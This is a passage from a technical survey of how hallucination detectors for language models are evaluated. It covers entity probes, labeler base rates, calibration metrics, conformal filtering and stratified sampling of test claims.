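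A detector needs the question to identify which claims are important, but including it can make the detector perform worse. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, all four open models got much worse. LLM-jp-4 labeled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, the date and the relevant passage, but 93% with the question and answer added. The models seemed to treat the rest of the answer as evidence for the claim.

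### Looking only at names, dates and citations

The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* target claims that are likely to be wrong. They focus on entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, so a probe can score it as the model writes it. Extracting a claim means waiting for the whole sentence, and extraction rewords the claim, so it no longer lines up with the original text. The researchers also argue that false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity.

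Most words in an answer don't belong to any entity. In training, the researchers weighted entity tokens ten times as heavily as other tokens so that "easy background negatives" wouldn't dominate. When testing on long answers, they scored only the entities, giving each one the highest score of any of its tokens. Easy words therefore had little influence on the probes and none on those test results. *HalluEntity* counts prepositions and conjunctions as entities, and prefers AUPRC to AUROC because so many of its true negatives are uninformative.

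These results are for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. LongFact contains general questions that call for long answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers didn't use in training.

| Detector | AUROC, LongFact | Recall at 10% false positives, LongFact | AUROC, HealthBench | Recall at 10% false positives, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
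| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with fine-tuned adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The test leaves out the easiest words, so the probes' lead over semantic entropy is more convincing than a similar lead over all tokens would be. The probes also did about equally well on dates, people, organizations and other common entity types, so no single easy type accounts for the result. They are less suited to errors in which every entity is real but the relation between them is false. For these errors, the labeling model sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as one about somebody joining the National Academy of Sciences in 1946.

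The prompts in these tests make errors more common than in ordinary use. The researchers asked the models for "as many specific details and examples as possible", and wrote thousands of new prompts because the original ones often produced vague answers. A user who doesn't ask for so much detail will get fewer dates and references, and probably fewer false ones, which lowers the detector's precision at any threshold.

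The short-answer test is also easier because it includes only trivia questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, in equal numbers. The better probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on this test, which excludes questions the model answered correctly only some of the time.

A higher AUROC can add very little recall at a usable threshold. In a later study, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels, using a Qwen model. On LongFact, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe, but its recall at 10% false positives was 70%, compared with 69%. These numbers need caution because the paper lists identical values for AUROC and accuracy, and at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

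### When the labels have a base-rate problem

Claude 4 Sonnet with web search produced the labels for the entity probes, so the labeler is a hallucination detector too, and its precision depends on how common hallucinations are. To test it, the researchers had a model insert 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. The labeler caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as hallucinated. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out as entities to check.

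If 100 of 1,000 entities are false, a labeler with these rates marks about 81 of them as hallucinated, along with 142 of the 900 true ones. So 64% of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong. The table shows how this share changes with prevalence. The last column is the highest AUROC a perfect detector could get with such labels, assuming the wrongly marked entities are a random sample of the true ones.

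| Entities that are really false | "Hallucinated" labels that are wrong | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.92 |

The probes scored 0.90, far above the limit of 0.68 that would apply if 10% of entities were false. False entities may have been much more common than that in the test, which is plausible given the prompts. Or the labeler may make fewer mistakes on real answers than it did in the check.

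A less favorable explanation is that the probes flag the same true entities that the labeler gets wrong. They were trained on its labels, and it counts an entity as hallucinated if a search finds too little information about it. An obscure but true detail could therefore get a high probe score and be wrongly labeled as hallucinated, which the test would count as a success. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, which is too small to tell these explanations apart. Using Claude Opus 4 as the labeler on 224 answers changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but both labelers are Claude models and may well make similar mistakes.

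Balancing a test set can hide how unreliable a detector's labels would be on the full set. BingCheck, one of the fact-checking datasets used in *MAD-Fact*, has 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones. The researchers kept all the false claims but only 100 of the true ones. On this sample, their system of debating models had 70% precision and 76% recall on false claims. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on the full set would be about 6%, so roughly 15 of every 16 claims it labeled false would be true.

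### Rare subjects

ChatGPT made far more errors in biographies of rarer subjects. A detector that flagged every claim about an obscure subject would catch many of these errors, but it would also flag many true claims.

*CLOSE* (2026) measured this effect for models that describe images. One of the four signals in its detector tends to flag rare kinds of object. In one dataset, rare objects made up 5% to 8% of all mentions but 29% to 50% of the mentions that signal ranked as most suspicious. More than half of those rare objects were really in the image. Combining the signal with the other three reduced the share of rare objects to between 13% and 23%.

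Rarity doesn't always predict errors, either. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models that assign standard medical codes to phrases in clinical text. The correlation between how often a concept appears in hospital discharge summaries and how often the models invented a code for it was only −0.04. Perhaps code numbers are hard to recall even for common conditions. Neither study shows how detectors of false statements in text perform on famous and obscure subjects, which someone checking biographies would need to know.

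### Small errors are harder to find

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, varied the size of an error while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. They added a larger or smaller number to the correct answers to questions about multiplication, years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They then had a Llama model read the sentences and calculated detection scores from its internal states. One of these, the attention score, reflects how strongly each token attends to itself. Its AUROCs were:

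| Questions | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting words | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Larger errors were easier to detect in every row. Pooling the three subjects hurt detection because the score varies more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. When Yeats and colleagues compared each answer's score with the scores of nearby numbers, the pooled AUROC for small errors rose to 0.89. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the model layer that worked best.

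A small error in a treatment threshold might hurt someone, while getting the date of a battle wrong by 50 years may not. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit of 606 flags that a checker raised on answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 (47%) were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest involved differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Most of the 59 distinct errors the experts confirmed were near-misses, with 42% giving a wrong numerical threshold and another 24% getting the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong. The audit covered only flagged statements, so it doesn't show how many near-misses the checker failed to flag.

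In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector found 98.9% of the overt errors in a sample of 50 human-labeled texts but missed 46.6% of the errors in a subtler group, which included bare amounts such as "3.3 billion" with no basis in the source. A test with mostly overt errors would have made the detector look nearly perfect. *CareGuardAI* (2026), which reports an AUROC of 0.77 on medical answers, similarly notes that its detector is better at finding fabricated mechanisms than plausible mistakes.

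### Medicine and law

Most tests of detectors in medicine and law report only one overall result, which reveals little about how well they catch dangerous errors. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested detectors on a mental-health chatbot's responses. One method, SAC3, was 86% to 90% accurate without flagging any responses. GPT models acting as judges found 9.3% of the hallucinations in one dataset and 1.6% in another.

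Some medical detectors instead raise too many false alarms. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The detector Lynx caught nearly all of the hallucinations, but its precision was only 36% to 57%, depending on the version of the assistant. Many of the false alarms were refusals or incomplete answers. The developers had GPT-5 sort the flags and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

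*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing for harm, because it compares judges with experts who counted only clinically significant errors. Most of the judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more, so they tended to understate the difference between a slightly flawed report and a very bad one. They found most of the false findings the researchers inserted, but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one.

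For law, Anaokar and colleagues report precision and recall only for everything that passes their detector's severity filter. Measuring whether a detector misses a larger share of serious legal errors than of minor ones would require severity labels that don't come from the detector.

### Twelve dangerous errors

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did use separate labels for harm. The study covers AI agents that look up information and place orders in a simulated patient record system. Ghafouri took runs that had passed two automatic checks and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Fixed rules sorted the errors into four levels of potential harm, though no clinician reviewed the levels. Six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

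Only two of the eight types of error are hallucinations in the usual sense. The agent either reports a value that contradicts the record or reports an order it never placed. Judges who were shown the full run flagged, on average, 49% of the contradictory values and 80% of the orders that were never placed, compared with 93% of tenfold dosing errors and 99% of wrong units. A detector's recall on dangerous actions is therefore a poor guide to its recall on false statements about them.

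The judges were better at catching the most harmful errors than the rest. The gap between the share of faulty runs they flagged and the share of matching correct runs they flagged was 16 points larger for the worst level of harm. But that level contains only 12 errors, nine of which are tenfold overdoses. The judges were good at spotting wrong doses in general, so the result may reflect the type of error rather than sensitivity to harm.

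Five judges caught all 12 errors. MedGemma, the only one trained specifically for medicine, missed four of the nine overdoses. A perfect record on 12 cases is weak evidence, since a judge that misses 22% of such errors would still catch all 12 about one time in 20. The paper's confidence intervals for those five judges run from 0% to 0% missed, because the method resamples the observed cases and the judges missed none of them.

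At the next level down, where an error could cause temporary harm that needs treatment, judges had the most trouble with misreported values. Most of the judges missed 18 errors at the two highest levels, all of them misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that a run was safe and found nine in which the judge's explanation mentioned the contradiction with the record but didn't treat it as a reason to flag the run. Showing judges the agent's reasoning also made them worse at catching misreported values, much as showing the surrounding answer misled the open models that checked Japanese claims.

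The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common errors are. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of runs contained an error, and 25% if 1% did. At 25%, checking a warning is worthwhile when the harm from a missed error is at least four times the effort of the check. An overdose clearly meets that condition, but many other errors in the test would not. A hospital setting a threshold would therefore need precision and recall for each level of harm, and 12 cases are too few to estimate them for the most severe level.

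## Does calibration on all claims carry over to risky ones?

Some detectors give each claim a probability of being true instead of a flag. A reader can then set a different standard for each claim, for example by checking a drug dose rated 95% likely to be true but accepting a page number with the same rating. This works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the claims it rates 95% likely are true. That has to hold for drug doses as well as for claims overall.

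### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With N claims in total and n in a given bin,

> ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score works claim by claim. With p for the confidence that a claim is true, and y equal to 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't,

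> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both, and neither changes if p is instead the probability that the claim is hallucinated and y marks hallucinations.

Suppose a detector gives 95% confidence to every one of 1,000 claims:

| Claims | Number | True | Accuracy | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 891 | 99% | 4 points too low |
| Substantive | 100 | 59 | 59% | 36 points too high |
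| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | none |

All the claims fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. But a reader who relies on the 100 substantive claims would expect five errors and get 41. Slight underconfidence on the many easy claims exactly cancels the large overconfidence on the few substantive ones.

This detector only repeats the average accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that anyone can push ECE toward zero this way. On new claims from the same mix, the average would be slightly off, so ECE would be near zero instead of exactly zero.

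The Brier score is harder to do well on because it is a proper scoring rule: a detector gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A second detector that gave the easy claims 99% and the substantive ones 59% would also have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the constant guess. A constant guess of the average accuracy a scores a(1 − a), and a calibrated detector improves on that by the variance of accuracy across its bins, which is 0.014 here.

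Easy claims also make a detector's Brier score look better. The first detector scores 0.048 on all claims, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But on the 100 substantive claims alone it scores 0.37, so a reader would do better to ignore it and say 50%. A Brier score should therefore be compared with a(1 − a) on the same claims, and the substantive claims should be scored separately.

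Developers often report neither measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

### Claim-level methods against a constant guess

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that assign a confidence to each claim in a long answer. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Most of the methods sample more answers from the same model. Claim-response entailment averages the probability that each of ten other answers implies the claim. Graph-based methods link each claim to the answers that imply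 it and measure how central the claim is in the resulting graph. Question-based methods turn the claim into a question and check whether the model's answers agree. The researchers dropped subjective claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the rest by comparing them with Wikipedia.

These are some of the results for biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those biographies, 72.3% of the claims were supported, and the last row is calculated from that percentage.

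| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (graph-based) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PageRank (graph-based) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Exact match (question-based) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Always saying 72.3% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

ECE was rarely below 0.1 for any method. The constant guess has the best ECE in the table and the worst AUROC. PageRank shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its ECE is poor because its scores are shares that add up to one over the whole graph. With dozens of claims, each share is tiny, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is almost as large as the accuracy itself. Rescaling the scores could fix this without changing their ranking.

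On the science and geography questions, no claim-level method beat the constant guess's Brier score by more than about 0.01 for any of the five models. The best methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.72 there, so their scores helped somewhat in telling true claims from false ones. But as probabilities, the scores were little better than using the average for every claim. Bouchard and colleagues likewise conclude that the methods are useful for ranking and filtering but limited as estimates of probability.

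They also tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on the other, using answers from Llama 4. They found only small losses and recommend reusing thresholds this way. However, with true claims as the positive class, as in their tests, accepting every claim would already give an F1 of about 0.81 on the biographies and 0.85 on the other questions. The question-based method scored 0.81 and 0.84 with either threshold. Claim-response entailment scored 0.84 on the biographies with the threshold chosen on them, but 0.81 with the one chosen on the other questions. A threshold that accepts nearly every claim will carry over well to any set where most claims are true, but it will be of little use there.

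Dropping subjective claims removes one kind of easy claim, but safe and generic claims remain. Bouchard and colleagues don't report calibration separately for these, so we can't tell from their results how miscalibrated the confidence is on substantive claims.

### Low ECE on trivia, high ECE on misconceptions

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on TriviaQA's trivia questions and TruthfulQA's misleading ones. Its method splits an answer into claims and scores each one by how often it recurs in other samples, by a check on the claim itself, or by a mixture of the two. The paper compared this method with two standard corrections to the probability of the whole answer. Temperature scaling uses one fitted number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme, and Platt scaling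 fits a curve using two numbers.

| Model and questions | Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | claim-level | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | claim-level | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Platt scaling | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.62 |

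On TriviaQA, the claim-level method has almost no calibration error by ECE, but temperature scaling has a better Brier score and ranking. The Mistral result is close to what a constant guess would get, since always saying 50% also gives a Brier score of 0.25. The DeepSeek-R1 row has an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307, which are hard to reconcile because a well-calibrated detector's Brier score can't be much above 0.25.

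The rise in ECE from 0.006 to 0.412 suggests that calibration on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to misleading ones. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the rise to GPT-4o's fluent, confident errors on TruthfulQA, and conclude that a detector needs outside evidence or active cross-examination as well as confidence on such questions.

That advice is sensible, but their numbers support it only weakly. The two ECEs come from different signals, recurrence across samples on TriviaQA and the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA. They also report the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all confidence thresholds, which is only 0.002 for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. Because the ranking is worse than chance, the error rate could be that low only if almost every answer was labeled correct. In that case the method's confidence was too low rather than too high. The labels may also be wrong,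 since *HalluScan* counted 93% of answers to the same kind of question as hallucinated.

### Moving a probability to a new prevalence

A detector's probabilities also reflect how common hallucinations were in the data used to fit them. Suppose half of those claims were hallucinated, and the detector now gives a claim an 80% probability of being hallucinated. If only 5% of claims are hallucinated in actual use, 80% is far too high. The correction uses odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

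> new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the new odds are 4/19, a probability of about 0.17. This is the precision formula again, applied to a single score instead of all scores above a threshold.

The correction assumes that only the share of claims that are hallucinated changes, while the distribution of scores among hallucinated claims and among sound ones stays the same. But that share often falls because a text contains more easy claims, which also changes the distribution of scores among sound claims.

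Take 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, 150 are true and substantive, and 800 are easy and true. Suppose the fitting data had no easy claims, and 20% of false claims and 5% of true substantive ones get the score that used to mean 80%. How many claims with that score are really hallucinated depends on how many easy claims get it:

| Easy claims that get the score | False | True substantive | Easy | Share hallucinated |
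|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 7.5 | 40 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 39% |
| none | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 57% |

The corrected figure of 17% is right only if easy claims get this score as often as true substantive claims do. A reasonable detector would almost never give "she is a person" such a high risk score, so the last row is more realistic.

For substantive claims, the correction makes every probability too low. A substantive claim that used to get 20% would now get 1.3%, although the true figure is 7.7%. Using the prevalence among substantive claims (50 out of 200, or 25%) fixes this and gives 57% and 7.7%, but it requires a way to recognize easy claims.

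### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering doesn't try to make each probability accurate. It deletes low-confidence claims until the remaining text meets an error target. With a permitted error rate α, the usual version works as follows:

1. Collect n answers to calibration questions, split them into claims, and label each claim as true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. For each answer, record the highest score that any false claim received. A threshold just above that score would remove every false claim from the answer.
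4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position k as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If k is greater than n, delete everything.
5. In new answers, keep only claims that score above the threshold.

If the new answers are exchangeable with the calibration ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order, the probability that a filtered answer contains no false claims is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) also gives an upper limit on this probability, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which holds if no scores are tied.

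The guarantee applies to whole answers, so a 95% target is much stricter than making 95% of the claims true. It holds even if the scores are bad, but the threshold then rises until little text is left. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in those answers. A single false claim with a high score can therefore remove most of the text from every later answer.

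### When an empty answer counts as a success

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it meets the target. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for models that decide when to search for more evidence. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and split each set 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. A claim's score measures how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the search query, so it reflects relevance rather than truth. Only supported claims count as correct, and counting irrelevant and unverifiable ones as errors raises the threshold.

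Without filtering, 65.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions were fully supported. With a 95% target, filtering left only 17.2% of answers non-empty, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as successes raises the overall figure to about 98%.

Out of 100 questions, about 83 get no answer, 15 get a fully supported one, and two get an answer with an unsupported claim. Filtering removes nearly all of the 35 faulty answers, but it also empties at least 48 of the 65 answers that were already fully supported.

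In a related study, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested models that follow a fixed search procedure. The last row of this table comes from that study, and all rows use a 95% target:

| Model and questions | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Fully supported, of non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
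| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |

For GPT-4o mini, 96.4% of all filtered answers met the target, although more than a quarter of the non-empty ones contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7%, but the share of those that were fully supported barely changed (70.3% and 71.7%). The share of surviving claims that were supported fell from 87.1% to 82.1%. The figures at the 95% target are very uncertain because each test of 30 had only about three non-empty answers, but they don't suggest that the highest-scoring claims were the most reliable.

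An empty answer is sometimes right, for example when the model has found no evidence. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* treats an empty answer as a failure when the source material contains the answer, as it did in the study's tests. The paper proposes reporting the share of non-empty answers, factuality among those answers, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. It also checks sufficiency separately for answers that were sufficient before filtering, to distinguish the filter's mistakes from the model's.

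In the same study, thresholds set on GPT-4's claims sometimes missed the factuality target on claims from other models, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true test claims with plausible false ones also pushed factuality well below the target. When a quarter of the test claims were replaced, including enough plausible false claims in the calibration set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty.

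### Are the surviving claims the bland ones?

Many confidence scores measure how often a claim recurs across samples, and safe claims recur the most. Every sample about Ada Lindqvist would call her a chemist, while the year of her doctorate might vary. A strict threshold could reduce her biography to this:

> Ada Lindqvist is a chemist who has built a career in science. Uppsala University is in Sweden.

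This would count as a success for the filter and as a non-empty, fully supported answer, so the separate figures for non-empty answers don't rule out this problem.

None of these studies sorts the surviving claims into easy and substantive ones, so the evidence is indirect. Bouchard and colleagues found that keeping only the more confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the supported share from 72% to about 90%. A filter that can only recognize easy claims could do the same. Suppose 40% of the claims are easy and always true. For 72% of all claims to be true, 53% of the others must be. If the filter keeps all the easy claims and fills the rest of its half with randomly chosen substantive ones, 91% of what it keeps is true. The reader would lose five out of six substantive claims, and the rest would be no more reliable than before. The real filter may do better,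 but we can't tell from its average accuracy.

Relevance scores, like those Rehman and Yeh use, may favor a different kind of easy claim, a sentence that restates the question, because it closely resembles the passages retrieved for that question.

Filtering can also break the argument that connects the claims it keeps. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which an earlier filter deletes one of two expressions for the slope of a line but keeps the next step, which sets the two equal. Each remaining claim counts as factual, but a reader can't follow the argument. Their own method keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. On mathematical problems, it reached 90% by this stricter standard while retaining at least 80% of the claims, so filtering doesn't have to remove nearly everything. Their definition still accepts true statements that are irrelevant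 to the question, but they consider a relevance requirement unnecessary because the models they tested consistently tried to answer.

### Guarantees for subgroups

The basic conformal guarantee, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also states, is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all questions. Suppose nine in ten questions are about famous people, and 4% of the filtered answers about them contain an error, compared with 14% of those about obscure people. The overall error rate is then 5%, which meets a 5% target, but someone who asks only about obscure people gets errors at nearly three times the target rate.

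Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the question. In the simplest case, each group of questions effectively gets its own threshold. They tested this on GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by views of each person's Wikipedia page. With one threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. The new method kept it close to the target in every group, but retained fewer claims about people whose pages were rarely viewed. The target was also loose, allowing up to three false claims in each biography, because the confidence scores were only weakly related to truth.

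They also address the loss of content. On medical questions, learning a better combination of confidence scores raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% at a 90% target. Another method lets the guarantee vary, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims and reporting the probability that they are all correct. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. A reader may well prefer the fuller answer despite its lower guarantee. In the tests, the reported probabilities were well calibrated, although GPT-3.5 had labeled the medical claims by comparing them with reference answers that were often written by models.

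Later methods have the same goals. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines scores from several models to keep more claims while meeting the target in each group. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features, and reports better reliability within subgroups.

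Calibrating by group can also improve ordinary probabilities. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) found that using group information made scores for model-written biographies better calibrated, even over the whole dataset. In the example with 1,000 claims, using separate probabilities for easy and substantive claims lowered the overall Brier score from 0.048 to 0.033.

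These guarantees resolve the objection about obscure subjects, but only part of the one about bland claims. Cherian and colleagues grouped questions in their tests, and within each group an empty or trivial answer still counts as a success. Requiring a filter to keep a minimum share of claims prevents empty answers, but if 70% of an answer's claims are easy, the filter can meet the requirement by keeping only those.

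A developer could instead calibrate separately for each type of claim, with one threshold for doses and another for dates, but would need enough labeled answers of each type. At a 95% target, step 4 deletes everything unless there are at least 19 calibration answers. With exactly 19, the threshold is again the score of the highest-scoring false claim among them. With only 12 answers containing doses, the strictest target that would leave any doses in the text is about 92%.

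## How can a test be built so that easy claims do not decide it?

A random sample of ordinary model output contains mostly easy claims and few errors, so a tester who wants a hundred dangerous errors would have to label thousands of claims to find them. The usual remedy in statistics is stratified sampling, which means sorting the items into groups, labeling a larger share of the groups that matter, and correcting for the unequal shares afterwards. For a hallucination detector, the steps are:

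1. Fix the unit and the label rule. *DeepFact*, for example, labels whole sentences, and one contradicted part is enough to make a sentence contradictory.
2. Set aside the uncheckable claims and sort the rest into groups before anyone sees a detector's scores. Otherwise, the tester could move the claims that a favorite detector gets wrong into a group that counts for less, perhaps without meaning to.
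3. Draw a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the substantive and likely-wrong claims. Every group needs some, because no correction can recover a group that nobody sampled.
4. Label the sample without showing annotators any detector's output, as Lin and colleagues did with their 1,161 authentic reviews.
5. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each group.
6. Weight the groups by their real sizes to estimate the detector's performance on the natural mix.

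### Reweighting two groups

Suppose a developer collects 10,500 claims from ordinary answers and sets aside 500 as uncheckable. Of the rest, 1,000 are substantive and 9,000 are easy. The developer labels 400 of the substantive claims but only 100 of the easy ones. Each labeled substantive claim stands for 2.5 claims, and each labeled easy claim stands for 90.

| | Substantive | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
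| Claims in the collection | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Labeled claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 90 | |
| False claims in the sample | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Correct flags in the sample | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| False alarms in the sample | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Correct flags, weighted | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| False alarms, weighted | 150 | 270 | 420 |

Precision is 56% on the enriched sample (80 of 143 flags) but 32% on the natural mix (200 of 620).

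Correcting for prevalence alone would give only 12%, because the enriched sample has few easy claims, which raises its false-positive rate to 16% from 4.3% on the natural mix.

Finding 100 false claims with a simple random sample would take about 4,000 labels instead of 500. The drawback of the 500-label design is that its estimate of natural precision depends heavily on three false alarms. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 100 runs from 1% to 8%, which puts natural precision between 18% and 45%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, uses Wilson intervals because they stay reliable near 0% and 100%, where the simpler normal approximation fails.

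Even if a sample of 100 easy claims contains no false ones, up to 3.7% of all easy claims could be false, by the same kind of interval. That would be about 330 claims, more than the 250 false substantive ones. If the detector missed them all, its overall recall would be 34% instead of 80%.

### Choosing what to oversample

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) used this kind of weighting to test detectors of money laundering. In one of its two sets of simulated transactions, 0.12% are illicit. The test sample from that set includes all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 of about a million benign ones. Flagging everything has a precision of 33.3% on the sample but only 0.123% on the full set. Seven open language models had F1 scores of 41% to 51% on the sample, where flagging everything scores 50%. After reweighting, the models' precision was 0.94 to 1.03 times the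 share of illicit transactions, about the same as flagging at random.

The sample also includes every benign transaction that earlier classifiers had scored as fairly suspicious, because detectors are most likely to raise false alarms there. Each of the other sampled benign transactions represents about 470, so a single false alarm among them can change the result a lot. In tests on classifiers not used to choose the sample, including the suspicious transactions cut the typical error in the estimated F1 from 4–7 points to less than 3. But the 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average.

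Nitarach and colleagues could keep every illicit transaction because they already had the labels. Someone testing hallucination detectors has to guess which claims are false. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, study this situation. They sort items into groups, then use a model's scores to favor likely errors within each group:

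> estimated error rate = sum over groups of (the group's share of all items) × (average of z × p/q over its labeled items)

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, q is the probability of drawing that item, and p is the probability of drawing it in a simple random sample of the group. Dividing by q corrects for some items being more likely to be drawn than others. On images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. On breast-cancer data, using scores without groups was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but using both was 1.65 times as efficient. On a second set of digits, however, scores alone were 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling and the combination only 2.2 times.

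Groups can also help when every item within a group has the same chance of being drawn. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated tests of a model for finding rare paragraphs about wages. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014.

How the tester chose the sample determines which figures need reweighting. Sampling by true label, as Nitarach and colleagues did, leaves recall correct and distorts precision. Sampling by the detector's verdict does the opposite. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) oversampled a judge's rarer verdicts and therefore didn't report accuracy, which "would mostly reflect our sampling choices". Sampling by claim group can distort overall precision and recall, but not the recall and false-positive rate within a group. *Sampling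 Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) found that with few labels, reported accuracy may depend more on how testers choose items than on the classifier.

### Importance and risk in DeepFact

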